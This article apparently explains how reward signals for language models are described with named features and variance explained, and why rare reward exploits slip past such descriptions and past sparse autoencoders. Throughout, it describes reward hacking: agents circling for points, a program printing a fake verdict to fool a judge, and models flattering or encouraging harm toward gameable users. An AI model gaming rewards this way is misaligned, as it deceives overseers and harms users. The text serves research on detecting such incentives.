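# The Unexplained Part of a Reward Signal: Variance Explained and Rare Incentives in AI Safety

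## What a reward signal is and what it means to explain its variance

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system makes an attempt, some procedure gives the attempt a number, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earned high numbers more likely. These numbers are the reward signal. For a language model, they often come from another large neural network, and nobody can tell by looking at that network what it rewards. Researchers therefore try to describe a reward with a short list of features that a person can understand, such as the correctness or length of an answer, and they grade the description by the share of the reward's variance that it predicts. A description that predicts 99% of the variance still leaves open whether the remaining 1% is safe to ignore.

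An unexplained 1% of the variance in a reward signal may be only noise, since most measurements contain some. But the percentage is usually calculated from attempts the model makes before training, and training changes which attempts it makes. A behaviour can account for almost none of the variance because the model almost never does it, and still become common if it earns a high reward.

### Rewards for language models

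A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of its target and gradually learns a sensible rule for switching the heater. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is normally a whole written answer, and the model receives one reward for the whole answer. Unlike the thermostat, which starts by switching the heater at random, a language model starts with what it has learned from text. The model before the training in question is called the base policy, or in many papers the reference policy.

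Training then repeats a cycle in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward signal scores them, and a small adjustment to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert points out that this can make behaviours robust that worked only occasionally in the starting model, which is the goal when the behaviour is careful reasoning. But if every answer to a prompt earns the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt. Many developers therefore keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

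The scores can come from several places. People can compare two answers and pick the better one, but they cannot do so for every answer in a training run, so developers fit a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people would prefer. The usual kind gives each answer i a score rᵢ such that

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)).

An answer that scores one point above another should win about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores five points above should win 99.3%. These predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would change none of them. This is one reason to study the spread of the scores rather than their level.

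When a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that must pass unit tests, developers can base the reward on that check instead of using a reward model. For tasks between these cases, they often use a second language model as a judge and give it a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt. In one rubric that Lambert reproduces, for a request to suggest artefacts for a museum exhibition, naming exactly five is a hard rule and clear organisation is a softer principle.

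All of these rewards are proxies. The designers want good answers, and what they have is a number that usually goes up when answers get better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, gives the standard warning that a policy trained to maximise a learned reward alone may exploit the errors in it. The usual precaution is to charge the policy for moving away from the base policy. Writing π for the trained policy and π₀ for the base policy, training then maximises

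average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL(π ‖ π₀), the KL divergence, is the average of log[π(y) / π₀(y)] over the answers y that π produces. An answer that training has made ten times as likely contributes log 10, or about 2.3, to that average, and an answer that has become a hundred times as likely contributes about 4.6. The KL coefficient β sets the price. Lambert derives the policy that solves this problem exactly:

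π*(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

So the ideal trained policy is the base policy with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. An answer whose probability is exactly zero stays at zero, however high its reward. This gives little protection in practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that language models usually give every possible next word-piece some probability, even if the probability of a particular long text is extremely small.

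The KL penalty is optional. Lambert lists several reasoning models, including Magistral and Skywork OR-1, whose developers removed it as training runs grew longer and rewards became less prone to exploitation. Others would replace it with a stricter penalty, the chi-squared divergence, which averages π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 instead of log(π(y)/π₀(y)). An answer that has become a hundred times as likely then contributes 99 instead of 4.6.

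Best-of-n sampling also applies pressure toward high reward, but without changing the model. The model draws n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets only the one with the highest score. This typically shifts the distribution of answers much less than reinforcement learning does, as measured by KL divergence.

Reward hacking occurs when optimisation of either sort raises the proxy reward at the expense of what the designers wanted, and a behaviour that earns reward in this way is called an exploit. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) names two common sources. A check on the final answer may omit something that matters, such as whether the reasoning is sound, and a reward model may have learned to favour features that merely accompany good answers, such as length or style. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a stricter definition with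 two conditions. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the situations and actions that the base policy produces, since otherwise it was never a reasonable proxy, and the policy optimised for the proxy must do worse on the true reward than the base policy did.

Their traffic simulation illustrates both halves of the definition. A few autonomous cars share a road with human drivers, the true reward is the negative of everyone's total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When the cars drive as people do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. When the cars optimise for average speed, they block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while the cars behind them never get on. The true reward falls from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the base policy's behaviour gives almost no evidence of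 how much proxy reward doing so would bring.

### Variance explained

Suppose an AI judge scores computer programs, and a researcher proposes that the score is 1 point, plus 2 for each test passed, plus 1 if the code has comments. The table applies this invented rule to six attempts, whose average reward is 6.

| Attempt | Tests passed | Comments | Predicted reward | Actual reward | Unexplained part | Its square | Squared distance of reward from average |
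|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | yes | 2 | 2.5 | +0.5 | 0.25 | 12.25 |
| B | 1 | yes | 4 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| C | 2 | no | 5 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| D | 3 | no | 7 | 7.5 | +0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| E | 3 | yes | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| F | 4 | yes | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Sum | | | | | | 1 | 43 |

The unexplained part, or residual, is the actual reward minus the prediction. The fraction of variance unexplained compares the squared residuals with the squared distances from the average, and R squared, the variance explained, is what remains:

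fraction unexplained = Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)² = 1/43 ≈ 0.023

R² = 1 − fraction unexplained ≈ 0.977

The rule explains about 98% of the variance in these six rewards. A rule that always predicted the average reward would score 0%, and a less accurate rule than that would score below 0%.

R squared can change with the set of attempts, even when the rule stays the same. On A, B and C alone, the average reward is 3.5, the squared distances from it add up to 2, the squared residuals add up to 0.75, and R squared drops to 0.625. The rule is as accurate on those three attempts as before, but there is less variation to explain. R squared also drops if a seventh program joins the original six. This program passes two tests, has no comments, and prints a line that the judge mistakes for an official verdict, which earns it 5 extra points. The rule predicts 5 and the judge awards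 10, so R squared falls to about 0.54, although the judge would have rewarded the trick all along.

Statisticians often complain about this behaviour of R squared. Shalizi (2024), in *The Truth about Linear Regression*, generated data from a single curve, the square root of x, plus a little noise, and fitted straight lines to samples from different ranges of x. R squared was 0.92 for values spread evenly between 0 and 1, 0.70 for values clustered around 0.5, and 0.77 for values between 2 and 3. A line fitted to all the data together had an R squared of 0.96, even though it was not a good approximation anywhere. University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless?* draws on Shalizi's teaching notes to show that a completely correct model gets a low R squared if the noise is large, and that a completely wrong model's R squared can come arbitrarily close to 1. In this vocabulary, "explaining"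 variance only means predicting it. A regression can make large systematic errors for particular inputs even when its errors average out to zero overall.

A reward's variance is measured over attempts by some policy on some set of prompts. An R squared of 0.99 therefore depends on the reward, the policy and the prompts, and it means little unless all three are stated. The choice of prompts can easily make an explanation look better than it is. If half the prompts are trivial and half are nearly impossible, a feature that tracks difficulty will predict most of the variance. But a model learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, and the explanation may predict those differences much less well.

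The unexplained part of a reward signal is sometimes noise and sometimes a consistent response to the text. If several people rate the same answer, some of the unexplained variance will be disagreement among them, which no list of features could predict. A trained reward model gives the same answer the same score each time, so any variance an explanation misses comes from something in the text that the model responds to. Much of this may be trivial, but training can act on all of it.

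### Three gaps that are easily confused

The unexplained part of a reward is the gap between the scores and a description of them. Researchers also study the gap between the proxy reward and the designers' true aim, and the gap between a network's internal activations and an approximate copy of them. People use words like "residual" and "error" for all three gaps.

The proxy gap does not depend on whether anyone can describe the proxy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), for example, defines a "preference residual" to formalise the discrepancy between the proxy and a gold reward that stands for the true aim. Computing the unexplained part in the table above requires the judge's scores and the features, but computing a preference residual requires the gold reward, which in practice nobody has.

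Researchers can at best use a better judge as a stand-in for the truth. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one AI judge to supply the training reward and a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) to score the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel counts a criterion as met only if all three models agree that it is. Any difference between the two scores must come from the judging. But the design cannot reveal a fault in the rubric, because both scores would share it, so the paper treats the panel as a stronger reference and not as the truth.

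The remaining gap concerns activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features, many of which a person can label. Its reconstruction error is the part of the activation that it fails to reproduce. This error is easy to confuse with the unexplained part of a reward because some researchers use such features to predict preferences or rewards. *SparseRM* (2025) uses a selected handful of them. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) gives each labelled feature a weight, so a reader can see, for instance, that a feature for guidance and support raises the score.

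Still, the share of variance that a reconstruction explains in an activation does not determine the share it predicts in the reward, as an extreme example shows. Suppose an activation consists of 100 numbers that vary independently and by equal amounts, and a sparse autoencoder reproduces 99 of them perfectly and replaces the last with its average. The reconstruction then explains 99% of the variance in the activation. A standard reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of the numbers in its final activation. If all the weight is on the replaced number, the reconstruction predicts none of the variance in the reward, but if all the weight is on the other numbers, it predicts all of it. The weights in a real reward model will be spread more widely.

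The proxy gap is also independent of the other two. A panel of wise examiners might give marks that track the designers' aim perfectly, even if no short list of features came close to predicting those marks. A reward can also be fully predictable and still reward the wrong thing. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) includes a deliberately simple example, a multiple-choice exam in which some questions come with a hint. The proxy reward is 1 if the model's answer matches the hinted answer, or the correct answer where there is no hint, and 0 otherwise. The true reward always depends on the correct answer. That description of the proxy explains 100% of its variance on any set of attempts, yet the proxy rewards a wrong answer wherever the hint is wrong.

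In an older, accidental case, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners with the game's score as its reward. The score came from hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed it would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but scored on average 20% higher than human players. Anyone who knew the game could have explained this reward completely. A complete explanation gives people a chance to object to a reward, but only someone who knows what the reward is for can see that it is wrong.

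### Two kinds of tail, and a running example

The tail of a distribution is its thinly populated end. In discussions of reward, the word can refer either to attempts the policy rarely makes or to attempts with unusually high or low scores. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. The two tails need not overlap. An answer that breaks into Latin halfway through may be one in a million and get an average score, while the highest scores in a large sample may all belong to ordinary answers that happen to be very good. Best-of-n selects for extreme scores, so it favours a rare behaviour only if that behaviour is also rewarded.

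The calculations that follow use one invented case. The reward for an attempt is its ordinary quality, which has a standard deviation of 1, plus 5 if the attempt contains a certain exploit. The untrained policy produces the exploit in 1 of every 10,000 attempts. An attempt with the exploit is therefore in the tail of rare attempts, but whether its score is also extreme depends on its ordinary quality.

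## Explaining a reward with named features, and what the score leaves out

To explain a reward, researchers usually collect scored attempts, or pairs of answers with the winner recorded, and extract features from the text. They then describe each feature in words, regress the reward on the features, and report how well the regression fits. A rare incentive can be lost at any of these stages, but readers mostly see only the final fit score.

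The approach goes back at least to 2024, when researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of a preference model (another name for a reward model). They found that the model penalised web addresses and gave higher scores to an exchange of thanks. They chose their examples by effect size from the 2,000 pairs of answers, out of about 155,000, whose scores differed most. Later work covers whole datasets. This allows an overall measure of fit, but that measure gives the most weight to whatever is common.

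### From pairs of answers to named features

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applies the whole procedure to seven preference datasets. Each entry has a prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred answer, usually chosen by a person. The method has three steps.

The first step is to find the features. A standard text model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder then learns to express these differences as sums of features. It has 32 features for each dataset, and on average 4 are active for each pair of answers. A feature's value is positive if the first answer has more of some property and negative if the second has more. This step doesn't use the votes, so the features describe how the answers differ, whether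 or not those differences matter to the voters.

In the second step, the researchers name the features. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and proposes a short description, such as "uses emojis". The researchers collect five candidate descriptions this way. For each candidate, another language model reads 300 new pairs and judges which answer fits the description better. The researchers name the feature with the candidate whose judgements correlate best with the feature's actual values. If this correlation could plausibly be due to chance, they drop the feature. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features remain.

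The third step brings in the votes. For each named feature, the researchers fit

P(first answer preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in length between the two answers. Including ℓ prevents a feature from getting credit merely because it goes with longer answers. They then convert β into a change in win rate. On LMArena, a public site where visitors compare two chatbots and vote, formatting such as headings and bold text raises an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points.

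A feature's label and coefficient can both be correct and still mislead. On another dataset, Community Alignment, answers that stress environmental sustainability lose 34 points. Three quarters of the people who voted describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the environment probably doesn't explain the result. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found irrelevant sustainability advice in replies to questions about formal clothes or building a website. A reward model trained on these votes might still learn to penalize sustainability even where it is relevant.

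### Why 67% of the gain is not 67% of the variance

To measure how much the features explain together, Movva and colleagues use them to predict the votes and report the AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen pair whose first answer won gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen pair whose second answer won. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Averaged over five datasets, the features reach 0.672, while a three-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned on the same kind of data reaches 0.766. The researchers report that the features achieve 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing and 84% of the gain from a regression on the full embeddings.

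The 67% is an average of five quite different percentages:

| Dataset | AUC of reward model | AUC of named features | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |

The named features explain the least in HH-RLHF, an early dataset about helpful and harmless answers. Movva and colleagues derive their features from the answers alone, and they suggest that some of what is missing depends on the prompt, such as whether an answer is correct for the question asked.

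None of these percentages is a share of variance. The AUC depends only on how the predictions rank the pairs, and the target is a noisy vote instead of a reward. An idealised case shows how far apart the two measures can be. Suppose that differences in reward follow a normal distribution, that the answer with the higher reward always wins, and that the explanation's predictions are also normal and have correlation ρ with the reward differences. Then

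AUC = 1/2 + (2/π) · arcsin(ρ/√2).

An explanation that predicts half of the variance (ρ² = 0.5) has an AUC of 0.833, which is two thirds of the way from guessing (0.5) to a perfect score (1).

The same formula roughly converts the published averages to correlations. The reward model's AUC of 0.766 corresponds to a correlation of 0.574 with whatever decides the votes, and the features' AUC of 0.672 corresponds to 0.377. If the features predict votes only through things that the reward model also responds to, the correlation between the features and the reward model's scores is the ratio of the two, about 0.66. Squaring this gives 0.43, so features that capture "67% of the signal" might predict only 43% of the variance in the reward model's scores. Real data will not fit these assumptions exactly, but quoting the 67% as variance explained probably overstates how much the features explain.

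Neither measure responds much to a rare exploit. In the running example, the exploit appears in 1 of 10,000 attempts, and so in about 2 of every 10,000 pairs. Even if an explanation ranked all those pairs as badly as possible, its AUC would fall by at most about 0.0004, which is less than one unit in the last digit shown in the table.

### How rare a named feature can be

With 32 features and 4 active in each pair, the average feature is active in 12.5% of pairs. The rarest feature that Movva and colleagues discuss, whether an answer gives real information about abortion, occurs in 4% of pairs. Their complete lists go lower, to 2% for answers about Israel and Palestine that lack substance and 1% for answers that ignore a request to reply with a single word. The exploit in the running example is about 50 times rarer than this last feature.

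A larger dictionary would have room for rarer features, but with 4 active per pair, it would need 20,000 features before the average one was as rare as the exploit. Movva and colleagues tried up to 128. On Community Alignment this gave them 72 distinct features instead of 24, but the average AUC across all seven datasets did not improve. They settled on 32 to balance coverage with ease of interpretation, which they describe as a judgement call. This seems sensible for someone who wants to know what a dataset mostly teaches. But the 48 extra features on Community Alignment were distinct ways in which answers differed, and an analyst who stops enlarging the dictionary when the AUC stops rising would miss them and stop long before reaching behaviour as rare as the exploit.

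An exploit without a feature of its own may still occur in pairs that activate a broader feature. For example, the trick described earlier, a printed line that the judge mistakes for an official verdict, might fall under a feature for structured formatting. The naming step is unlikely to reveal the trick, because the language model's instructions are to find the single property consistent with all five examples. If four examples show ordinary headings and the fifth shows a fake verdict, the right answer under those instructions is "structured formatting".

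### A dangerous preference in the explained part

A short list of features can still include a dangerous incentive, as the most alarming result in the same paper shows. On LMArena, refusing a request lowers an answer's win rate by 31 points, the largest effect of any feature in that dataset, and the feature is active in 16% of pairs. Movva and colleagues read the pairs where it was strongest and found that the refusals were mostly correct responses to toxic requests, while the winning answer often supplied what the user had asked for.

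They then reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% with the original model to 46.2% with the new one. Guessing scores 25%, so far above 8.9% that the original model must have learned to prefer unsafe answers. Accuracy on other kinds of questions did not change detectably. The same correction also changed the ranking of chatbots on LMArena, moving 16 of 30 models by at least 50 rating points.

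Other researchers already knew that training on LMArena votes made models less safe. The features showed which votes were responsible, while a competing method that asks a language model to propose general principles missed the pattern. This is good evidence that short explanations are useful. People's bad preferences are often common, and 32 features can be enough to find them.

It is weaker evidence for the score. The features explain LMArena better than any other dataset, at 93% of the available gain, but LMArena also contains the most dangerous preference. The useful step was reading the list and thinking about the item at the bottom.

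### One procedure, three values of R squared

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) regressed a reward itself instead of votes, which are an indirect target. They trained 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three simulated settings. In Therapy Talk, the model coaches people with ongoing problems such as substance abuse. In Action Advice, it is a general assistant, and users ask about a harmful step they have not yet taken, such as starting to smoke. In Political QA, users ask about political topics. The reward comes from another language model that plays the user and predicts how satisfied that user would be.

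Half of the simulated users are "gameable", meaning they want encouragement or agreement even when it is bad for them. To see how much the reward increased with harm, the researchers had a separate model score each answer from 1 to 10. In the two advice settings, the score measures how much the answer encourages the harmful behaviour, and in the political setting it measures how closely the answer follows the user's ideology. They collected 15,636 answers to gameable users and regressed the reward on this harm score, first alone and then with simple features of the text.

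| Setting | R² from harm score alone | R² with text features added | Standard deviation of reward | Standard deviation of unexplained part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political QA | 0.652 | 0.698 | 2.73 | 1.50 |
| Action Advice | 0.291 | 0.477 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Therapy Talk | 0.054 | 0.241 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

The last column follows from the two before it, since the unexplained part's standard deviation is √(1 − R²) times the reward's. Political QA has the highest R² but also the largest unexplained part, because its rewards vary about three times as much.

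To choose the text features, the researchers read the answers whose reward differed most from the reward expected from the harm score. They turned what they noticed into counts of cautious phrases, refusals, questions to the user and so on. Caution lowers the reward in all three settings, and in Therapy Talk it matters more than the harm score does. Asking the user questions raises the reward in both advice settings. The researchers were surprised that words such as "however" raise the reward in Political QA, where users want agreement. Many of the answers mentioned the opposing view first and then explained why the user's view was right. This way of choosing features is the closest thing in these papers to a search of the unexplained part of the reward, though it still favours departures common enough for a reader to notice a pattern.

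Eshuijs and colleagues warn against concluding from the R squared of 0.054 that the reward in Therapy Talk barely favors harm. R squared depends on the sample, and the answers in Therapy Talk were milder. Human raters gave them an average of 2.1 for harm on a five-point scale, against 3.3 in Action Advice. Suppose the judge in Action Advice, where R squared was 0.291, stays the same but the standard deviation of the harm scores halves. The variance due to harm falls to a quarter, from 0.291 to 0.073 of the original total, while the rest stays at 0.709. R squared drops to 0.073/0.782, or about 0.09.

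The timing of the sample matters for the same reason. In Therapy Talk, the Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started training with no measurable difference in how harmfully they treated gameable users and other users. By the end, the 4-billion-parameter model exploited gameable users more than the smaller models did. A regression on its first answers would have had almost none of this exploitation to explain.

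### Looking within small groups of prompts

One way to deal with rarity is to look for patterns within parts of a dataset. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) did this in *Anatomy of Post-Training* with Dolci, a public preference dataset. They first used a sparse autoencoder on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to predict which features the preferences would strengthen or weaken. They then trained the model on Dolci by direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

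They made these predictions in two ways. The global analysis starts from a kind of response, such as a refusal, and finds the parts of the dataset where it is unusually common or rare among the winning answers. The local analysis starts from a kind of prompt and finds how the winning answers to those prompts differ from the losing ones. After training, the researchers compared the predicted changes with the real ones, and R squared was 0.9 for the global predictions and 0.58 for the local ones. These figures measure how well the analysis predicted changes in features, not a share of a reward's variance.

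The global analysis found that training on Dolci makes models comply with unsafe requests, and the trained model did become worse at refusing them. The local analysis found that training also made the model more likely to go along with users' speculative physics, and to add links, nearly all of them invented, when a prompt concerned a sensitive topic. Bhalla and colleagues note that a purely global analysis may miss such behaviours. The groups of prompts in the local analysis often contain only about 0.1% of the data. The local predictions were less accurate, which the researchers find unsurprising because so small a group may not change the model noticeably.

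A group containing 0.1% of pairs is an improvement on a feature that occurs in 1% of them, but it helps only with behaviour concentrated in particular groups. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, the exploit in the running example would appear in about 20. If all 20 belonged to one group of 100 similar prompts, the exploit would affect a fifth of the group and would be easy to notice. If the exploit worked equally well on any prompt, it would affect 0.02% of every group, and dividing the data by topic would not help.

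### Features that rise with the reward

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, start instead with what training changed. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and saved 13 checkpoints during training. The reward was 1 for a correct number inside the required answer markers and 0 otherwise. They trained a single sparse autoencoder on activations from all the checkpoints so that they could follow the same features across them.

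In one analysis, they kept the features whose average activity had a rank correlation of at least 0.8, positive or negative, with the training reward. The features that grew responded mostly to layout: paragraph breaks, new lines, section markings and the boundaries between steps of reasoning. One of the paragraph-break features had a correlation of 0.93.

A causal test suggests that the method didn't simply miss something deeper. The researchers took the features that training had amplified most and added them to the untrained model's activations. The share of answers that were both correct and properly marked rose from 5% to 19%, close to the trained model's 17.5%. Ignoring the markers, accuracy rose only from 27.5% to 33%. So in a short training run, the model mostly learned layout, which the reward reinforced.

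The 0.8 cut-off can still exclude features that matter here, such as one for a behaviour that the model discovers late in training. Suppose the reward rises at every checkpoint, and a feature is inactive for the first ten and then climbs through the last three. Its rank correlation with the reward is only 0.74, so the analysis discards it.

In another of their runs, the model's answers to its training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 after heavy training. It had learned to give only the answer in the required markers, and its reward stayed high. It still wrote solutions of normal length for problems outside the training set, so testing only on those would have missed the change. The autoencoder is a separate limitation because it fails to reproduce about 52% of the variance in the activations.

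### What the filters cost

Each filter in these studies has a good reason. Movva and colleagues test whether a feature's description fits, and then whether the feature predicts votes. They apply a Bonferroni correction to both tests, dividing the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, so the tests become stricter as the number of features grows. For their global analysis, Bhalla and colleagues split the data in half and keep an effect only if it has the same direction in both halves. If only two pairs contain a pattern, there is an even chance that both land in the same half, leaving no evidence about it in the other.

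The extra data the correction requires is easy to calculate for an exploit that always wins. If there is no real effect, each pair is a coin flip, so the two-sided probability of n wins out of n is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. The table gives the number of wins needed to pass the threshold and the size of the dataset that would contain that many exploit pairs on average, if 2 in every 10,000 pairs are exploit pairs.

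| Features tested | Corrected threshold | Wins needed, with no losses | Pairs needed in dataset | False findings expected without correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 6 | 30,000 | 0.05 |
| 32 | 0.0016 | 11 | 55,000 | 1.6 |
| 20,000 | 0.0000025 | 20 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

The last column shows why the filters are needed. Without any correction, a dictionary large enough to include the exploit would produce about a thousand features that seemed to affect the reward but did not. Somebody would have to investigate each one, and a language model would have given most of them plausible names. The correction removes nearly all of these features but requires about three times as much data. With 10,000 pairs, the exploit is missed with or without the correction, because two wins out of two don't meet any of these thresholds.

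For an incentive this strong, the significance test is often not the main obstacle. The LMArena releases that Movva and colleagues used contain about 240,000 votes before filtering. If an exploit occurred in 2 of every 10,000 pairs, there would be up to 48 examples, more than enough to pass the strictest test in the table. The exploit would have been missed at an earlier step, because none of the 32 features would have represented it. A weaker incentive, which won only 60% of the time, would need far more pairs, and the significance filters would be the main reason for its removal.

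### Ranking by variance or by size

An analyst with a long list of features must also decide which to examine first. If a feature occurs in a fraction p of attempts and adds b to the reward when present, it contributes p(1 − p)b² to the variance. The exploit in the running example contributes 0.0001 × 25, or 0.0025, which is about a quarter of one percent of the total. A formatting habit that occurs in half of all attempts and adds 0.1 to the reward contributes 0.25 × 0.01, which is also 0.0025. A ranking by variance therefore ranks the two equally, although the exploit adds 50 times as much reward each time it occurs.

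A reward model's weights offer another way to rank. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, applies these weights to the features of a sparse autoencoder. If w is the list of weights, r is the reward, and the autoencoder rewrites the final activation as a sum of features with strengths fᵢ and directions dᵢ, then

r ≈ Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ) + constant.

The product w · dᵢ is the reward that feature i adds per unit of strength. Calculating it requires no examples, so a feature that is active only once in 10,000 attempts can still rank first if the autoencoder has learned it.

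Nadaf proposes two measurements to assess the value of short explanations. The first is whether a few features have a much larger w · dᵢ than the rest. The second is whether a small fraction of the features, taken from the top, accounts for most of the variance in reward on fresh data. The April 2026 paper lists this as its next priority and reports no result. The first measurement could reveal a rare incentive. A positive result on the second would show that short lists can predict ordinary rewards well, but it would not help find rare incentives, because they appear just as seldom in fresh data from the same policy.

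A high value of w · dᵢ would still be only tentative evidence that the reward model rewards a behaviour. In two widely used reward models, Nadaf compared how much each internal component contributed to the score with how the score changed when the component's activity was replaced with its activity on a worse answer. The average rank correlations were −0.26 and −0.03, so the contributions did not show which components the score depended on. The comparison used only one pair of answers for each of three kinds of question, and it covered the network's layers rather than autoencoder features. But the same caution applies to features, so before reporting that a reward model rewards some rare behaviour, it is worth writing a few answers that contain it and checking their scores.

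## What sparse autoencoders leave unreconstructed

Ranking features by their effect on the reward works only for features that the sparse autoencoder has learned. Training reduces the autoencoder's average error in reconstructing activations, and that error does not depend on the reward. A behaviour that is rare in the training text contributes little to the average error, even if a reward model would score it very highly.

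### How a sparse autoencoder works

To train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers run text through the model they are studying and record its activations at one layer. Each token, meaning a word or part of a word, yields one activation x. The SAE's encoder turns x into a code z, which has one number for each feature:

z = ReLU(Wx + c)

Here W and c are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then turns the code back into an approximate activation:

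x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1 that belongs to feature i, and b is a constant offset. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to minimise the average, over tokens, of

‖x − x̂‖² + 2λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty proportional to total feature activity, which drives most of the code to zero. The 2 is there only to simplify the algebra below. The dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has numbers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 features for activations of 2,304 numbers, with an average of 80 to 320 active per token.

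Some newer designs control the number of active features more directly. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest numbers in the code and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, and its penalty counts active features instead of adding up their strengths.

Researchers commonly report three numbers for a finished SAE, as O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) do in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. One is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains. Another is L0, the average number of active features. The third is the loss recovered, which measures how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. If L is the model's normal prediction loss, L_SAE its loss with the reconstruction and L_zero its loss with the activation set to zero, then

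loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_zero − L).

Loss recovered can make a reconstruction look better than it is, because it uses setting the activation to zero as the baseline, and that does enormous damage. Suppose the loss is 2 for the original model, 3 with the reconstruction and 12 with the activation set to zero. The loss recovered is 90%, but the increase of 1 in the loss means the model's probability for the correct next token has fallen to 37% of its original value, as a geometric mean. Rare damage barely lowers the percentage. If the reconstruction instead added 5 to the loss on one token in 10,000 and nothing elsewhere, the loss recovered would be 99.995%.

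### Why rare concepts lose out

Suppose a concept appears in a fraction p of tokens. When it appears, it adds a vector of length a to the activation, in a direction that no existing feature covers. The squared error on those tokens is then a², so the concept adds pa² to the average loss.

Now give the concept a feature of its own with strength z. The cost on those tokens becomes (a − z)² + 2λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ, where it equals 2λa − λ². The saving on each token is a² − 2λa + λ², or (a − λ)², so

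reduction in average loss = p(a − λ)² ≈ pa² when λ is small.

If a is less than λ, activating the feature would add more penalty than it would remove in reconstruction error, so the feature stays at zero. The table shows the calculation for three invented concepts with λ = 0.1.

| Concept | p | a | pa² | Exact reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1 in 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.081 |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.000081 |
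| Rare but strong | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |

A feature for the common concept reduces reconstruction error 1,000 times as much as one for the equally strong rare concept. The rare concept would need to be about 32 times as strong for its feature to reduce the error equally. The strength a measures how much the concept changes the activation, and is unrelated to the 5 points that the exploit in the running example adds to the reward. A reward model could give a large weight to a direction in which activations barely change.

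A rare concept also competes with combinations of common concepts for features in the dictionary. Suppose two common concepts, each of strength 1 and at right angles to each other, appear together in 1% of tokens. The SAE can represent such a token with two features or with a single feature that points halfway between them. By the same algebra, the loss on that token is 0.38 with two features and 0.273 with the single one. Adding the combined feature therefore reduces the average loss by 0.00107, 13 times as much as adding a feature for the rare concept. Some of the features in a larger dictionary will represent finer divisions of what the SAE already represents.

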